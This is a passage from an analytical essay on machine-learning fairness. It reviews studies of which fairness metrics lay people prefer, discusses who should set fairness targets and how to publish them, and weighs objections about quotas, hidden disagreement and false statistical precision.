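Researchers have also tried to find out which metric ordinary people consider fair. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each test showed ten imaginary people, their true outcomes and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory and why. Software chose each new test based on earlier answers, so 20 tests were usually enough to identify which of four metrics a person's choices followed. Randomly chosen tests would have required at least 600.

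Statistical parity best matched the choices of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. The researchers had expected people to favour equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for medicine. In a smaller trial, where participants saw the gap on each of the four metrics before choosing, statistical parity matched 17 of 20 people for crime but only 9 of 20 for cancer.

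This evidence for statistical parity is weaker than it looks. Statistical parity is the easiest of the four metrics to judge at a glance, because people can ignore the true outcomes. One participant whose choices matched it explained that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend". The participants had no personal stake in the result, and 74% of them were liberal, compared with 33% of the US population. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a different set-up could lead to different conclusions.

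They also asked people to choose between three algorithms that traded accuracy against equality.

| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| 2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

People gave accuracy more weight for predictions about skin cancer or jail time than for predictions about flu symptoms or bail. But algorithm 3 is less accurate than algorithm 2 for both women and men, so anyone who chose it accepted levelling down. The survey may partly show that people are less willing to accept that when lives are at stake.

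The result was very different when researchers explained the metrics first. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) worked with 18 people who had no background in AI and who might be subject to credit ratings. In individual sessions, each person used an interactive tool that explained eight metrics, then ranked their top three. Nobody put statistical parity first. Seven chose conditional statistical parity, six chose counterfactual fairness (a person's result would stay the same if their sex, for example, were different) and five chose consistency (similar people get similar results). Two participants tied counterfactual fairness and consistency for first place. The largest gap between groups that participants would accept ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points.

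The participants then met in three teams to agree on a metric. The first team voted and settled on conditional statistical parity, with counterfactual fairness as a backup for complaints. Members of the second team each kept to their original choice until they agreed to combine three metrics. The third team held a debate, which a few members dominated, and put counterfactual fairness first. All three teams resolved their disagreement by combining metrics, which doesn't settle what to do when those metrics conflict.

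Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) gave people more freedom in a follow-up, *I think this is fair*. They asked 26 people which features of a credit applicant needed protection, and which metric and tolerance to use for each. Again nobody chose statistical parity. Twenty people used different metrics for different features, and participants designed their own metric for 28 of the 128 choices. Besides sex and age, 15 people wanted to make sure the system did not discriminate by whether an applicant had given a telephone number.

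The contrast between 80% and nobody probably has several causes. The credit studies explained the metrics, used a different setting and different participants, and offered options that the 2019 experiment did not include. Conditional statistical parity is closely related to statistical parity, so people who chose it may have shared the earlier participants' concern with selection rates but wanted to allow for a borrower's job or savings. One of the 18 objected even to that, because older people have had more time to build a credit history.

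Cooper objects that studies which match metrics to public opinion assume that people are good judges of what is fair. The objection is correct if someone uses the 80% figure to prove that statistical parity is the right target. But people affected by a decision may deserve a say in it even if they are not experts on justice, and they may know things that a designer does not, such as how a rejection would affect them. Their say is limited if researchers let them choose only from a ready-made list. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) criticises earlier methods for this, noting that people often want metrics of their own.

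If two-thirds of applicants come from group A, a majority vote could result in a target that suits group A. The employer shouldn't decide alone either, since it has its own interest in the result. It would be sensible for the employer to supply the costs and the frontier, and for members of both groups to discuss them. A body that answers to more than the employer could then decide. For a public service, that body could be an elected authority or a regulator.

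### Publishing the choice

Other people need to be able to see the decision, whoever makes it. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), guidance for civil servants from the UK's Alan Turing Institute, recommends that the team building a system publish a Fairness Position Statement. In it, the team states which fairness metric it uses and explains why in plain language, so that everyone affected can review the choice. Under the guidance, the choice must be lawful and fit the particular use, and people from several disciplines should make it together.

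This would clearly improve on the usual practice of citing earlier studies. But a team could follow the instructions without giving a tolerance, evidence for its labels or a review date. The guidance also tells teams to write the statement after they have finalised their choice of metric. By then they may have built the system, so acting on a persuasive objection would be expensive. Publishing a draft before training begins would make objections more useful.

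Plain language also has to be accurate. Leslie and colleagues describe equal true positive rates as making a model's accuracy equivalent between groups. A reader could take this to mean the model makes mistakes equally often in each group, which the metric does not require. Suppose a test for heart failure detects 90% of cases in both groups, but gives a false alarm to 5% of healthy people in one group and 30% in the other. True positive rates are equal, but the second group gets six times as many false alarms per healthy person. A short example with numbers would prevent the misunderstanding.

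### Quotas, disagreement and false precision

Some people will object that a written target is a quota. Wu and colleagues discuss a related criticism, which they call "latent affirmative action", that any group metric gives some group an advantage, such as a lower cut-off.

The strength of the objection depends on the target. The employer's statement sets no number of interviews for group B. If only ten people in the group were qualified, interviewing eight of them would meet the 80% rate. A binding rule that 56 of every 100 people from each group get an interview is much closer to a quota, and someone who opposes quotas has good reason to oppose it.

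Leaving the target unwritten wouldn't remove the problem. Wilms and Heitz examined a training method that reduces the gap in selection rates without access to anyone's group. When the gap was small, the model in effect applied different cut-offs to the two groups, because other features revealed each person's group. An employer that uses such software may be treating the groups differently without knowing it. A written target at least lets a rejected applicant find out what the software is designed to achieve.

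A written target can also hide disagreement by making a compromise look like a consensus. In the EARN study, for example, the second team accepted a combination of metrics although nobody had changed their mind. An organisation can reduce this risk by recording who disagreed and why, and by reporting results for the main rival targets. The employer could report that it meets its target of equal true positive rates, that selection rates differ by 18 points, and that two members of the staff council wanted to close that gap. Zheng and colleagues similarly suggest that when several targets remain defensible, evaluators should report the range of results instead of defending one number.

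The objection about false precision is the hardest to answer, because figures such as 75% and 5 points can look more scientific than the judgements behind them. They can also be more precise than the data allow. With 60 qualified people in group A and 30 in group B, chance alone would push the gap above 5 points in about half of all hiring rounds. Reducing these false alarms to about one in 20 would require roughly 370 qualified applicants from group B and twice as many from group A.

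The employer could pool several rounds of hiring, accept a wider tolerance, or admit that it cannot yet tell whether the classifier meets the target. More applicants would not help it decide whether a 5-point gap is acceptable. AP-Bench has the same limitation on a larger scale. Chance could account for a divergence of only about 0.03, but changing the target changed individual comparisons by about ten times that amount. Reporting the scores to three decimal places describes the uncertainty due to chance well but leaves out the uncertainty due to the choice of target.
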